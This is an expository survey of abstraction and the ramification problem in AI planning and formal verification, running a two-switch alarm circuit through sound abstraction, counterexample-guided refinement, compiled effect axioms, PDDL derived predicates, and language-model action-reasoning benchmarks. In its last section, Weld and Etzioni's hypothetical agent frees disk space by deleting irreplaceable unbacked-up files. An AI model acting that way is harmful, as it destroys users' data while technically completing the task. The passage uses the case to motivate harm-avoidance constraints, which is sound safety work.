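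*Automatically Generating Abstractions for Planning* (Knoblock, 1994) describes ALPINE, a program that goes further by removing facts from the states and the operators as well as from the preconditions. If a robot only has to move boxes between rooms, ALPINE can leave out the doors, because the robot can open them when it gets there. If the goal includes an open door, the doors stay in. ALPINE selects what to leave out so that filling in the details never undoes anything the simpler plan achieved, but it doesn't guarantee that the details can be filled in. If a door turns out to be locked and there is no key, the planner has to go back and find another route.

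Planners also use simplified problems to guide a search. A pattern database is a table of the number of steps to the goal from each state in a small version of the problem. The planner looks up states of the full problem in this table to estimate which are closest to the goal.

In all these methods the planner finishes its plan in the full problem, so a poor simplification slows planning but doesn't make the final plan wrong.

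### Simplifying so that proofs carry over

Verification has no such final check, because engineers simplify a system when they can't search the full version, so the simplification itself has to be trustworthy. *Abstract interpretation* (Cousot and Cousot, 1977) gave a general theory of how to do this for computer programs by running them on approximate values. Suppose we replace every number with its sign. The product of two negative numbers is then positive, but the sum of a positive and a negative number could be positive, negative or zero, and the analysis has to allow for all three. If a divisor still comes out positive in every case, the program never divides by zero at that point. Patrick Cousot described the method as "sound (and sometimes complete) approximation" in *A Personal Historical Perspective on Abstract Interpretation* (2024).

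Clarke, Grumberg and Long (1994), in *Model Checking and Abstraction*, used similar techniques for model checking, in which a program searches the states that a system can reach. Let h be a function that translates each detailed state into a simple one. Several detailed states may have the same translation. The simple system approximates the detailed one if two conditions are true:

1. If the detailed system can start in s, the simple system can start in h(s).
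2. If the detailed system can step from s to s′, the simple system can step from h(s) to h(s′).

In other words, the simple system simulates the detailed one. It matches every step the detailed system can take, and it may also have steps that the detailed system lacks. A simple model that meets both conditions is an over-approximating abstraction.

In one example, Clarke and colleagues verified a circuit that multiplies two 16-bit numbers, which has over four billion possible pairs of inputs. They replaced one factor and the result with their remainders after division by m, and ran the check for m = 5, 7, 9, 11 and 32. These five remainders determine any number below 5 × 7 × 9 × 11 × 32 = 110,880, which covers every 16-bit result. The whole verification took just under 30 minutes on a workstation of the time.

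They kept the other factor in full, because the circuit uses that factor's individual bits to decide when to add. They also noticed that a multiplier could have passed by always reporting an overflow, so they used a second abstraction to rule this out.

### Which conclusions carry over

Suppose the simple model counts h(s) as bad whenever s is bad, and a program has shown that the simple model can't reach a bad state. Could the detailed model still reach one? If it could, there would be a run

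s₀ → s₁ → … → sₙ

that begins in a starting state and ends in a bad one. By condition 1, the simple model can start in h(s₀). By condition 2, applied to each step in turn, it can follow

h(s₀) → h(s₁) → … → h(sₙ)

But h(sₙ) is bad, which contradicts the program's result. So the safety proof also holds for the detailed model. For a proof about one particular plan, matching steps must also belong to the same action, so that a toggle in the detailed model corresponds to a toggle in the simple one.

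A proof that a goal can be reached doesn't carry over this way. Suppose a simple model keeps the light and drops both switches. The model has a run in which the robot toggles sw1 and the light comes on, because this happens in the full circuit when sw2 is closed. But if sw2 is actually open, the light will stay off however many times the robot toggles sw1.

Requiring *every* run of the simple model to reach the goal helps, but it isn't quite enough either. A model that leaves out the cover over sw1 has a one-step plan that always closes the switch, but the robot can't take that step if the cover is shut. Clarke and colleagues make the same point about deadlock, where a system gets stuck. Because abstraction adds behaviour, the detailed system may get stuck even if the simple one can always move, so engineers have to prove a stronger property about progress. One of the three adds in a footnote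 that the stronger property is the one worth having anyway.

### The circuit with only one switch and the alarm

Suppose h keeps sw1 and the alarm and drops sw2 and the light. The full circuit's seven possible states then become four. In two of the seven, sw1 is open and the alarm is silent, and these two differ only in the position of sw2. Closing sw1 sets off the alarm in one of them but not in the other, so condition 2 requires the simple model to contain both steps.

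A modeller could write the rule for closing sw1 in three ways:

| If sw1 closes while the alarm is silent | Allows what happens with sw2 open | Allows what happens with sw2 closed | Result for the robot's plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| the alarm may or may not start | yes | yes | no safety proof |
| the alarm always starts | no | yes | no safety proof |
| the alarm never changes | yes | no | a false safety proof |

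Only the rule "may or may not start" gives an over-approximating abstraction. With that rule the safety proof fails, as it should, because the robot's plan does set off the alarm. If someone else can operate sw2, the simple model needs one more step, in which the alarm starts without sw1 moving. This happens when that person toggles sw2 while sw1 is closed and the alarm is silent.

The rule "always starts" leaves out the possibility that the alarm stays silent, even though it looks more cautious. Suppose the building's owner relies on the alarm as a warning and specifies that it must sound whenever sw1 is closed. If sw1 starts open, a program can prove that the specification holds in the model where the alarm always starts. The proof is wrong if sw2 is open. Predicting the worst is therefore safe only for the harm the modeller had in mind, whereas an over-approximation is safe for any specification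 about sw1 and the alarm.

The rule "never changes" belongs to the reduced model left by variable dropping, in which the modeller deletes a variable and the effects that occur through it without replacing them.

### Why deleting a variable is sound in plain STRIPS

Planning researchers have deleted variables since the 1970s, and in plain STRIPS this does give an over-approximation. An operator's add list A and delete list D are the same in every state where the operator applies. If K is the set of atoms the modeller keeps, it makes no difference whether she deletes the others before or after the action:

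((S \ D) ∪ A) ∩ K = ((S ∩ K) \ (D ∩ K)) ∪ (A ∩ K)

The left side performs the detailed action and then simplifies the result, while the right side simplifies everything first and then performs the simple action. Deleting atoms from the precondition never makes it harder to satisfy, so the simple action is possible whenever the detailed one is. Every detailed step therefore has a matching simple step. Knoblock borrows the term "theorem increasing" for such abstractions, because anything provable in the original problem is provable in the simple one, but not the reverse. So if no simple plan reaches a bad state, no detailed plan does.

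The method works because STRIPS makes the modeller write out every effect. After she deletes sw2 and the light, the two operators for closing sw1 (one for each position of sw2) become

- close sw1 and start the alarm;
- close sw1.

Both operators are now possible in the same state, so the alarm may or may not start. But the checker must treat them as two outcomes of one hand movement. If a plan can name the second operator, the checker will find that plan safe, as if the robot could choose whether the alarm goes off.

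In a language with conditional effects, such as ADL, a single action description contains the effect "when sw2 is closed, the alarm starts". Deleting sw2 from the model makes the condition meaningless. If the modeller then deletes the whole conditional effect, the alarm never changes, and if she deletes only the condition, the alarm always starts. Srivastava, Russell and Pinto (2016), in *Metaphysics of Planning Domain Descriptions*, give a rule that avoids both mistakes. If an effect depends on a deleted fact, the simple action is modelled as one that may or may not produce that effect. The simple action then allows at least every outcome of the detailed one.

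Causal rules make it easier to get this wrong, because an effect can depend on a variable that its own description doesn't mention. Suppose a model has the rules sw1 ∧ sw2 ⇒ light and light ⇒ alarm, and the modeller decides that the light doesn't matter. If she deletes the light and both rules, the model still contains the switches but no longer connects them to the alarm. If she had first run Lin's compiler, it would have produced an axiom that predicts the alarm directly from the switches. She could then have deleted the light without changing any other prediction. So a program should derive the indirect effects before anyone deletes the variables that carry them.

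### Refining a model that is too cautious

An over-approximation can also make a safety proof fail for a safe plan. Suppose sw1 is closed and the alarm is silent, so sw2 must be open. The robot opens sw1 and closes it again. In the real circuit, the alarm stays silent. In the model with only sw1 and the alarm, opening sw1 leads to the state "sw1 open, alarm silent", which also represents a circuit with sw2 closed. In the model, the alarm can therefore start when the robot closes sw1 again, so the safety proof fails.

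Srivastava and colleagues call an abstraction non-Markovian if the real effect of an action on a simple state depends on the path that led to that state. Here the simple state omits the fact that sw2 is open, which is part of the path.

As Clarke and colleagues put it, a formula that is false in the abstract system may or may not be false in the original. Clarke, Grumberg, Jha and colleagues (2000), in *Counterexample-Guided Abstraction Refinement*, automated the obvious response, which is to check:

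1. Search the simple model for a run that reaches a bad state. If there is none, the safety proof is finished.
2. Otherwise, try to follow that run in the detailed model. If this works, the system really is unsafe.
3. If it doesn't work, find the simple state where the run breaks off, split it into more detailed states, and start again.

In the example, the program first finds the run in which the alarm sounds after sw1 closes again. It tries this run in the full circuit, where the run fails because sw2 is open and the alarm stays silent. The state "sw1 open, alarm silent" causes the mismatch, so the program splits it by the position of sw2. The next search finds no bad run, and the proof succeeds without the light. In the robot's original plan, sw2 is closed at the start, so the program can complete the bad run in the full circuit and correctly reports that the plan is unsafe.

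Their experiments included a Fujitsu hardware design with about 500 latches, each storing one bit. These allow about 3 × 10¹⁵⁰ combinations, so it is very useful to be able to add detail only where it is needed to rule out a false counterexample.

An exact abstraction never produces false counterexamples, because every step in the simple model is possible from every detailed state that the step's starting state represents. But Clarke and colleagues found that requiring exactness generally leaves very little room to simplify. A model in which any action may change anything is the opposite extreme. It over-approximates every system with the same variables, so nobody can use it to prove anything of interest.

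### Robot tasks with too little or too much caution

In the blocks world, a standard test problem for planners, a robot stacks blocks on a table. The usual description of picking up a block requires only that the gripper is empty and nothing is on top of the block. Srivastava and colleagues point out that a real arm also has to get past the other blocks. The standard description would suit a robot that lifted blocks by suction or magnetism and was either infinitely tall or hung from an infinitely high ceiling. A planner that uses this description can return a plan that an ordinary robot can't carry out.

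The description leaves out a ramification, among other things. Putting a block down can obstruct the gripper's way to another block, depending on the shapes and positions of both. A modeller who ignores this removes a variable and an effect that the action has through that variable. A planner may then produce a plan in which the robot obstructs its own access to something it needs later.

The model is sound if the "may or may not" rule applies to every placement, but then no plan is certain to work. Any block the robot puts down might obstruct any other, including the one it would have to move to clear the obstruction. The same thing happens if the modeller leaves out whether the gripper is holding a block. The action "place" moves a block only if the robot is holding it, so in the simple model "place" may or may not move the block, and no action is certain to move anything.

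Some of this uncertainty arises because the model omits a choice that the robot controls. Suppose the robot can approach a location from the left or the right, and the gripper ends up on the side the robot came from. If the model leaves out the direction of approach, the action has two possible results. A planner that assumes the environment picks the result can't find a plan guaranteed to leave the gripper on the left, even though the robot could ensure this by approaching from the left. Srivastava and colleagues therefore distinguish ordinary nondeterminism from "angelic" nondeterminism, in which the agent chooses the outcome.

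A safety proof depends on getting this distinction right. If the modeller labelled the alarm's behaviour as angelic, the planner would choose the outcome in which the alarm stays silent. Srivastava and colleagues prove that the angelic label is correct if the deleted fact has the same value in every detailed state under consideration, so that only the robot's choices can affect the outcome. The position of sw2 does not meet this condition, because the simple state includes detailed states with sw2 in each position.

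They also suggest marking an effect as undetermined. The description of placing a block then states what certainly happens, with a note that the action may add some obstructions. A separate program works out the geometry for a proposed plan. If the plan is impossible, that program reports why, and the planner looks for another. A modeller could treat the alarm the same way, with a note on "close sw1" that the alarm may start. Completing a safety proof would then require checking the wiring, or at least a model of it.

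### Plans at two levels of detail

For a plan to carry over, each simple step has to correspond to something the robot can do. In 2017 Bita Banihashemi, Giuseppe De Giacomo and Yves Lespérance worked out the conditions for this in the situation calculus, and extended the work in *Abstracting Situation Calculus Action Theories* (2024). They start with a high-level theory, a low-level theory and a mapping between them. The mapping turns each high-level action into a small program of low-level actions, and each high-level fluent into a low-level formula.

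In their example, a company has to take a shipment from a warehouse to a café. Two lines of the mapping are

deliver → unload, then get a signature

Priority → BadWeather ∨ Express

The high-level theory has no fluent for the weather. It has a rule that priority shipments can't take Route B, and the planner doesn't know whether this shipment has priority. A high-level plan that uses Route C on that stretch follows the rule either way.

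The high-level theory is a sound abstraction if every possible low-level world has a high-level counterpart whose actions match it in both directions. If the high-level theory implies that a plan is possible and reaches its goal, the low-level theory implies that some way of carrying out the plan is possible and reaches the goal too. The modeller could describe the alarm circuit this way by reusing "armed", which is true when sw2 is closed, from the causal model and leaving its starting value unknown. The theory would then imply neither that the alarm will sound nor that it won't. Unlike the "may or may not" model, it would also handle the robot that opens sw1 and closes it again, because a closed sw1 and a silent alarm imply that the circuit isn't armed.

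Soundness in this sense covers only the situations before and after each high-level action. Between the unloading and the signature, the shipment is off the van and nobody has signed for it, but the high-level theory has no situation for that moment. If the safety specification forbids leaving a shipment unsigned for, every delivery violates it, and checking the high-level plan won't reveal this.

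*Abstraction of Nondeterministic Situation Calculus Action Theories* (2023), by the same three researchers, allows for uncertain outcomes. It splits each action into what the agent does and how the environment reacts. In its example, a tyre may go flat on any stretch of road, and only some places have a spare. The direct route passes through a place without one, where a driver could be stranded, while a longer route has a spare at every stop. The researchers prove that a high-level strategy that works however the environment reacts can be refined into a low-level one, provided the agent can always complete each high-level action at the low level. That condition again concerns the low-level theory, so someone must already have written that theory.

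Banihashemi and colleagues also define the converse, complete abstraction, in which the high-level theory must imply everything the low-level theory implies about high-level plans and conditions. *A Syntactic Approach to Computing Complete and Sound Abstraction* (2024) shows that, once soundness is established, completeness can be tested by comparing the starting facts. The high-level starting facts must be equivalent to what remains after combining the low-level starting facts with the mapping and then "forgetting" the low-level fluents.

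Forgetting is a precise operation in logic, and it differs from deleting. To forget a true-or-false fluent in a formula, we replace it with "true" in one copy and "false" in another, and join the copies with "or". Applied to the effect of an action, it gives the sound version of the circuit. Write alarm′ for the alarm's value after somebody closes sw1. In the full circuit,

alarm′ ≡ sw2 ∨ alarm

Forgetting sw2 gives

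(alarm′ ≡ true) ∨ (alarm′ ≡ alarm)

which simplifies to

alarm ⊃ alarm′

If the alarm was already sounding, it keeps sounding. Otherwise, it may or may not start. Deleting sw2 from the first formula would instead have left alarm′ ≡ alarm, the axiom that the false proof used.

### Soundness relative to what?

All the results above, like Beckers and Halpern's test for causal models, compare a simple model with a detailed one. An engineer can forget sw2 only if the formula contains it. If the detailed model omits the second switch, a sound abstraction of it will support the same false conclusions about the alarm. The reduced model is an exact abstraction of itself, so it passes every test in this literature if nobody has a more detailed model to compare it with.

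Counterexample-guided refinement has the same limit. It can restore a variable that the abstraction removed, but it can't add one that is missing from the detailed model. It may also remove a justified warning. Suppose a cautious modeller lets the alarm change freely in the simple model, while the detailed model contains no connection between sw1 and the alarm. The program will find a run in which the alarm sounds, fail to reproduce it in the detailed model and classify it as false. It will then refine the simple model until the warning disappears.

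Without the refinement, letting the alarm change freely would have covered any wiring, including wiring nobody had thought of. This is one reason some proposals for guaranteed safe AI call for world models that over-approximate the world. But the modeller can let a fluent change freely only if she has included it in the model. At the pumping station, modelling leaks more cautiously would not have revealed the danger to the greenhouse plants.

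## 2000 to 2026: indirect effects in planners and language models

A program that searches for plans may compute the next state many thousands of times, so it helps to have every effect of an action listed in advance. Writing the list by hand takes a lot of work. In Thielscher's circuit with a main switch and ten sub-circuits, describing the effects of toggling the main switch takes 2,048 action laws.

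Part of that overhead comes from the notation. With ADL's conditional effects, closing the main switch has ten effects ("bulb 3 comes on when switch 3 is closed"), opening it has another ten, and the ten smaller switches need two each. These 40 effects spread the same facts about the wiring over 22 actions. If every bulb gets a light detector, the modeller has to find the 20 effects that turn on a bulb and add a detector to each, although ten sentences like "bulb 3 triggers detector 3" would state the same facts.

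Planning researchers prefer to write only the ten sentences. A program can then compile them into the action descriptions before planning starts, or the planner can apply them after every action. More recently, researchers have tested whether a language model can apply them.

### McIlraith's closed-form axioms

Sheila McIlraith wanted to add actions to the constraints that engineers already used for diagnosing faults. McIlraith (1997), in *A Closed-Form Solution to the Ramification Problem (Sometimes)*, describes a procedure for this, and a journal version, *Integrating actions and state constraints*, followed in 2000. Her example is the water supply of a power plant, where a pump fills a vessel called the header, which feeds the boiler. One of the constraints is

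power normal ∧ pump normal ∧ pump on ⊃ water entering the header

If somebody turns on the pump, minimal change allows three outcomes: water enters the header, the power supply fails, or the pump breaks. The last two are as absurd as the second switch in the alarm circuit opening by itself.

McIlraith noticed that people tend to write such formulas with the result on the right. She therefore treats the formula as a definition of the fluent on its right-hand side, and assumes that a fluent changes only through the effect axioms and constraints that define it. No constraint has "power normal" on the right, so turning on the pump can't affect the power supply. For this action the assumption gives

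water after ≡ (power normal ∧ pump normal) ∨ manual filling ∨ water before

Manual filling appears because another constraint makes it a source of water, and "water before" appears because a siphon keeps the water flowing until somebody stops it. The right side refers only to the situation before the action, so a planner only has to look up values. This is what McIlraith means by a closed-form solution.

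The procedure requires fluents that can be arranged in layers, each depending only on the layers below. At the power plant, the switches and faults come first, then the water, then an alarm that sounds if the boiler is on and no water is entering. Gear wheels that turn each other can't be layered this way because each wheel's motion depends on the other's. *A General First-Order Solution to the Ramification Problem* (Strass and Thielscher, 2010) uses loop formulas to compile rules with loops as well.

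Even without loops, the compiled axioms can become long. One example is a row of switches connected by an upper and a lower wire. A straight switch keeps current on the same wire, and a crossed switch moves it to the other. Current therefore leaves a switch on the upper wire if it arrived there and the switch is straight, or if it did not arrive there and the switch is crossed. That condition contains the previous switch's output twice, so after plain substitution through ten switches, the formula for the last output contains the first input 1,024 times.

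The form of a constraint also matters a great deal when it is read as a definition. If somebody wrote the alarm circuit's constraint backwards, as sw1 ∧ ¬light ⊃ ¬sw2, the procedure would treat it as a definition of sw2, and so as a way for the first switch to open the second. The formula would still be true of the wiring, so an electrician who checked only for that would not find the mistake.

McIlraith acknowledges that her procedure relies on an informal completeness assumption. She then gives the assumption a formal basis by proving that a version of prioritized circumscription yields the same axioms as the procedure, and that when there are no constraints, these are Reiter's successor state axioms. The proof shows that the compiled axioms follow a precise policy about change, but not that the engineers wrote a constraint for every pipe.

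### Lin's compiler, step by step

Lin's compiler turns causal rules into operators that a STRIPS-style planner can read. Take a table with three blocks and the action stack(1, 2), which moves block 1 from the table onto block 2. The modeller writes a precondition and a single effect, on(1, 2). The rest comes from general facts about blocks:

- a block that is on another block is not on the table;
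- a block can be on only one other block, and can have only one block on it;
- a block is clear if no block is on it.

The compiler writes one equation for each fluent, again with init for old values and succ for new ones. The direct effect gives

succ(on(1, 2)) ≡ true

For "block 1 is on the table", the compiler collects every rule that could make it false:

succ(ontable(1)) ≡ init(ontable(1)) ∧ ¬[succ(on(1, 1)) ∨ succ(on(1, 2)) ∨ succ(on(1, 3))]

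Since on(1, 2) is true after the action, this reduces to false, so block 1 has left the table. By the definition of "clear", block 2 is no longer clear. The equation for "block 3 is on the table" reduces to its old value. The compiler then puts each fluent that becomes true on the add list and each that becomes false on the delete list:

| Part of stack(1, 2) | Formulas | Who supplied them |
|---|---|---|
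| Precondition | ontable(1), clear(1), clear(2) | the modeller |
| Add list | on(1, 2) | the modeller |
| Delete list | ontable(1), clear(2) | the compiler |

Replacing 1 and 2 with x and y gives an operator for any number of blocks. Lin proved that this kind of generalisation is correct for some classes of domain and found that it often works in others.

The benefit is clearer when somebody changes the model. In a version with a gripper, the action "pick up" requires the block to be on the table. Lin dropped that requirement so that the gripper could also take a block off another block, then ran the compiler again. The new operator also deletes the block's position on whatever it was resting on and has conditional effects that make the block underneath clear. A person editing the operator by hand would have to notice that relaxing a precondition creates new effects.

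Lin also found an omission of this kind in a published collection of planning problems. In one problem, a monkey can pick up a knife, a glass or some bananas and walk to another place. The hand-written operator for walking changes only the monkey's position, so in the model anything it is carrying stays behind. Lin points out that if the bananas start at location 1, no plan can get them to location 2. The same operator would let a program prove that a knife the monkey is carrying does not move when the monkey walks. The compiler derives the missing effects from Lin's rules, such as "if the monkey has the knife and is at X, the knife is at X".

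Compiling all 27 actions of the monkey problem took eight seconds on a computer of the time. Working out the conditions for context-dependent effects took about 90 per cent of those eight seconds, and no known method for this step is fast in the worst case.

### Derived predicates in PDDL

Most planners today read problems written in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL). Since 2004, the PDDL standard has let modellers declare some predicates "derived", so that the planner works out indirect effects itself. Actions directly change only basic predicates. After each action, the planner computes the derived ones from rules called axioms and treats any it can't derive as false.

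The light in the alarm circuit needs only one axiom:

light ⇐ sw1 ∧ sw2

No action mentions the light, which has no inertia of its own, so the planner recomputes it in every state. The alarm is more awkward because it keeps sounding after the light goes out. A modeller can handle it with a basic predicate, "triggered", and two axioms:

alarm ⇐ light

alarm ⇐ triggered

Every action then gets the extra effect "when the alarm is sounding, triggered becomes true". The alarm is sounding in the first state where the light is on, so any later action makes triggered true.

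Axioms can also refer to themselves. Two of them are enough for an electrical network of any size:

powered(x) ⇐ battery(x)

powered(x) ⇐ powered(y) ∧ connected(y, x)

If two lamps are connected only to each other, the planner concludes that neither has power, just as the gear wheels couldn't start each other.

A modeller could translate such axioms into ordinary effects, and some researchers thought planners should do without them. *In Defense of PDDL Axioms* (Thiébaux, Hoffmann and Nebel, 2005), which extends a 2003 conference paper with the same title, gave the axioms a precise meaning. It also proved that, in the worst case, any general translation makes the problem description, the plans or both grow faster than any fixed power of the original size.

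Removing the axioms from the network roughly illustrates the trade-off. The modeller can lengthen the description by writing out every route from a battery to a lamp as a separate condition, or lengthen the plan by adding bookkeeping actions that spread the power one wire at a time. A bookkeeping step for each wire is still manageable, so this network isn't the worst case. In experiments by Thiébaux and colleagues, planners that handle axioms directly also did better than translation.

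The theorem is consistent with the successes of McIlraith and Lin, because McIlraith excludes rules that refer to themselves, and Lin's compiler accepts only finite lists of objects and can still take a very long time.

### Language models on listed and unlisted effects

A language model can read a description in English and predict what happens, with no compilation step. *ActionReasoningBench* (Handa, Dolin and colleagues, 2024) tested how well the models of the time did this. It used eight domains from international planning competitions, including blocks, trucks, satellites and a robot with grippers. A planner generated action sequences, and a logic program computed the true state after every step. The test set has 3,498 questions about sequences of 1, 10 or 19 actions. Of these, 2,195 are true-or-false questions and 1,303 ask for a free answer, such as a list of everything true of an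 object after the actions.

With the ordinary descriptions, which spell out the effects, GPT-4o answered 57 to 60 per cent of the free-answer questions correctly, depending on the length of the sequence. Llama-3.1-70B answered 39 to 46 per cent correctly, and Llama-3.1-8B 12 to 22 per cent.

The researchers then rewrote the descriptions so that some effects followed only from constraints. In the blocks domain, for example, a block is "stable" if it is clear and on the table, and "clear" itself depends on which blocks are on which. Such chains have up to four levels. Because of the cost, the researchers used the reasoning model o1-preview only for this part, which covers three kinds of question about states and effects. The table gives GPT-4o's range over the same three kinds of question without the constraints, and then average scores with them:

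| Actions | GPT-4o, free answers, no constraints | GPT-4o, free answers | o1-preview, free answers | GPT-4o, true or false | o1-preview, true or false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73–88% | 0% | 25% | 81% | 86% |
| 10 | 74–82% | 0% | 23% | 57% | 79% |
| 19 | 67–77% | 0% | 8% | 57% | 71% |

The zeros look worse than they are, because a free answer has to include every true property and GPT-4o often left out the derived ones. It did better when asked about properties directly, although guessing would score about 50 per cent on true-or-false questions. The sample is also small, since the standard errors imply about 38 free-answer questions with constraints. o1-preview got seven of these right, so its overall score of 18.4 per cent is a rough estimate.

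Handa and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o's training data included these well-known domains and that the model reproduced their usual effects instead of applying the new constraints. The models also made frame mistakes. On longer sequences, they became less accurate about facts that no action in the domain can change, such as which locations are connected.

Wu and Liu (2025), in *ProRAC*, got much better results from the same generation of models by changing the procedure. A language model first extracts the starting state, the actions and the question. It then processes one action per call, checking the preconditions and writing out the complete new state, and compares the last state with the question. With GPT-4o, accuracy on questions about effects in one transport domain rose from 45.5 to 91.3 per cent. But accuracy fell on some other tests. GPT-4o dropped from 80 to 53 per cent on questions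 about complete states in a domain where a robot visits locations, and the smaller GPT-4o-mini dropped from 85 to 60 per cent on questions about effects in the gripper domain.

Wu and Liu relate the models' errors to the frame, ramification and qualification problems. In the alarm circuit, a frame error would be to open sw2 for no reason, a ramification error would be to leave the bulb dark after both switches close, and a qualification error would be to operate a switch whose cover is shut. But their prompts contain a hand-written description of each action's preconditions and effects. High scores are therefore mostly evidence that a model applies these descriptions carefully, and weaker evidence that it can find effects nobody listed.

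Emami, Qiang and Graf (2026), in *A Close Look At World Model Recovery in Supervised Fine-Tuned LLM Planners*, tested whether the state of the world could be read from a model's internal activations. They trained versions of Gemma 2, a small open model, on valid plans until the models solved similar problems almost perfectly, then fitted simple linear classifiers to the activations. The classifiers recovered which actions were possible and the values of some predicates, but not all. Models trained on random sequences of actions usually did better on this measure than models trained on the best plans. A model can therefore produce good plans even when such classifiers cannot recover every fluent from its activations, so a correct plan is weak evidence that the model has tracked the indirect effects.

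These three studies used models from 2024, which newer models have long since surpassed. None of the studies tested a 2026 model on ramification constraints, so their percentages don't indicate how well current models handle them.

### A 2026 theorem about knowledge graphs

A knowledge graph stores facts about individuals, such as "Amir has a pass", together with an ontology, a set of general definitions and constraints. Sharafi and Shahbazi (2026), in *Alternating Abduction and Planning over Temporal Dynamic Knowledge Graphs*, add actions to such graphs. In their example, a person may enter a laboratory only if cleared, and the ontology defines the term:

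Cleared ≡ Trained ⊓ HasPass

The symbol ⊓ means "and". Clearance does not appear in any action. Training Amir and issuing him a pass add two facts, and a program called a reasoner derives that he is cleared.

If A is the set of stated facts, D the facts an action deletes and I those it inserts, the next set is (A \ D) ∪ I, the STRIPS update again. In July 2026 Sharafi and Shahbazi published a proof that this update solves the ramification problem, in the sense that it meets five conditions:

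| Condition | How the update meets it |
|---|---|
| Every new state respects the ontology | the ontology is part of every state |
| Inserted facts are true, and stated facts persist unless an action deletes them | both follow from the formula for the next set |
| All other changes follow from the direct ones | the reasoner derives them from the new set |
| The modeller supplies no list of indirect effects, exemptions from inertia or causal rules | the update uses only the state, the action rules and the time |
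| The program reports a contradiction instead of silently repairing it | the reasoner checks each new state for consistency |

They justify the third condition by noting that anything that follows from part of a set of facts also follows from the whole set. If an action adds no new facts, the resulting set is part of the old one, so it can't support a new conclusion. A conclusion disappears only if every minimal set of facts that supported it has lost a member, so Amir is still cleared if he has two passes and loses one.

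Constraints that forbid a combination work differently from definitions. Suppose the ontology forbids anything from being both A and B, the graph contains the fact that x is A, and an action makes x a B. The program could remove the old fact or refuse the action, and the ontology gives no reason to prefer either. The same choice arose with the emperor's decree about yellow blocks and the spring between two switches. In this case, the program reports the contradiction and stops, and a modeller who wants the old fact removed must add the deletion to the action.

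An action also can't delete a derived fact directly. An instruction to delete "Amir is cleared" has no effect while the facts about his training and pass remain.

The conditions are weaker than they may sound, because a bad prediction can satisfy all five. Describe the alarm circuit with the definition

Lit ≡ Sw1Closed ⊓ Sw2Closed

and suppose the graph states that sw1 is open and that the circuit is not lit, but doesn't record the position of sw2. Someone closes sw1. The stated fact "not lit" persists, since no action deletes it. The reasoner combines it with the closed first switch and concludes that sw2 is open. That conclusion follows from the new set of facts, so it counts as a proper indirect effect, but in the real circuit sw2 is closed and the light comes on.

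The old backward inference from the constraint returns here because the graph contains "not lit" as a stated fact. The problem goes away if the modeller leaves that fact for the reasoner to derive. If she keeps it but also records that sw2 is closed, the reasoner finds a contradiction. Sharafi and Shahbazi note a related difference from Winslett's method. Given "P or Q", their reasoner can conclude Q when "not P" is inserted. The same inference led Aunt Agatha's robot to conclude that the television was on the other duct.

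The theorem also assumes a reasoner that always answers correctly. Five reasoners gave identical results on the six benchmark problems. But some have an incremental mode, which saves time by updating earlier results, and the modes that the researchers could test gave some wrong answers after facts were removed. A checker that relied on such a mode could wrongly certify a plan, even with a perfect model.

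### When nobody described the effect

Suppose now that the model contains sw1 and the alarm, but no rule, constraint or definition connects them:

| Method | Alarm after somebody closes sw1 |
|---|---|
| McIlraith's or Lin's compiler | same as before |
| PDDL, alarm as a basic predicate | same as before |
| PDDL, alarm as a derived predicate with no axioms | silent, whatever happened before |
| Knowledge graph that states the alarm is silent | silent |
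| Knowledge graph that doesn't mention whether the alarm is sounding | unknown |
| Language model | no fixed answer |

A derived predicate is false in every state if the modeller forgets its axioms, so the effect of this mistake depends on which predicate she chose. If she chose "alarm", the alarm is silent in the model and every plan passes the check. If she chose "silent", every plan fails, so she would soon look for the mistake.

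The knowledge graph's "unknown" is the entry that best reflects the available information, but it makes proofs difficult. If the graph doesn't state that the alarm is silent, the program can't even prove that the alarm stays silent when nobody does anything. The modeller has to state that the alarm is silent at the start before the program can prove anything about it. The second of the five conditions then preserves that fact through every action that doesn't delete it.

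Unlike the other methods, a language model can draw on information that nobody put into the description. This may have hurt GPT-4o's performance on the rewritten domains, if it did fall back on remembered effects, but it could help someone reviewing a planning model. If an engineer asks what else might happen when a robot closes an unfamiliar switch, a language model might well mention other devices on the same circuit. The benchmarks don't measure this ability, since they give the constraints in the question and grade the answer against them. The suggestion can't serve as a premise in a proof, but the engineer could use it to decide which wire to trace before she accepts the axiom that the alarm never changes.

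## 1994 to 2025: machine-checked plans and where their inertia premise sits

In 1994, Daniel Weld and Oren Etzioni designed a method for a planner to look for harmful effects while it is still choosing actions, and they stated plainly what the planner has to know for the method to work. Later researchers wrote programs that check finished plans, and then proved those programs correct. All of this work relies on the premise that actions have no unlisted effects, but the premise is harder to find in the later programs.

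### A planner that avoids disturbing things

Weld and Etzioni (1994), in *The First Law of Robotics*, imagine a software agent whose user asks it to free some disk space. The agent succeeds by deleting irreplaceable files that nobody has backed up. To prevent this, they let the user impose constraints of the form dont-disturb(C). For the files, C is

written-to-tape(f) ∨ isa(f, file)

which means that f is on the backup tape or still exists. A plan satisfies the constraint if C stays true, after every action, of each f it was true of at the start. The agent doesn't have to repair violations that were already there. Such constraints can't conflict with one another, since an agent that does nothing satisfies them all.

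Before adding an action to the plan, the planner compares each listed effect of the action with each constraint. Deleting paper.tex, for example, violates the constraint above unless the file is on tape. If the planner finds a possible violation, it has four options. In the circuit, the constraint is dont-disturb(¬alarm), and the robot wants to close sw1 while sw2 is closed:

| Option | What the planner does | In the circuit |
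|---|---|---|
| Disavow | adds the action anyway, because the harmful effect was already true at the start | unavailable, since the alarm starts off silent |
| Confront | makes the condition for the harmful effect false before the action | open sw2 first |
| Evade | makes another part of the constraint true, such as by copying the file to tape | unavailable, since the constraint has only one part |
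| Refuse | leaves the action out and looks for another way | fails, since nothing else closes sw1 |

With a complete description of closing sw1, the planner therefore finds the plan "open sw2, then close sw1", which reaches the goal without setting off the alarm. In the reduced model, the only listed effect of closing sw1 is that sw1 is closed. That effect violates nothing, so the planner adds the action without needing any of the four options, and the robot sets off the alarm.

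Weld and Etzioni also define a weaker constraint, restore(C), which allows the agent to disturb something if it puts it back by the end. For instance, an agent might have to uncompress a file to read it and then compress it again. If the robot could silence the alarm, it could satisfy restore(¬alarm) by setting the alarm off and then silencing it, even though the noise might disturb the neighbours.

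The planner needs complete and correct information about the starting state, and nobody else may change the world. Weld and Etzioni also ban general facts such as state constraints, and require each action description to list all the action's effects. They write that this "sidesteps the ramification problem", and in a footnote they call the requirement unpalatable but standard in planning. In return, the test for violations is fast, with a running time that grows roughly with the number of listed effects multiplied by the size of the constraints. In their conclusion, they ask how to relax the assumptions of a static world and complete information, but not how to manage without a complete list of effects.

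### What a plan validator checks

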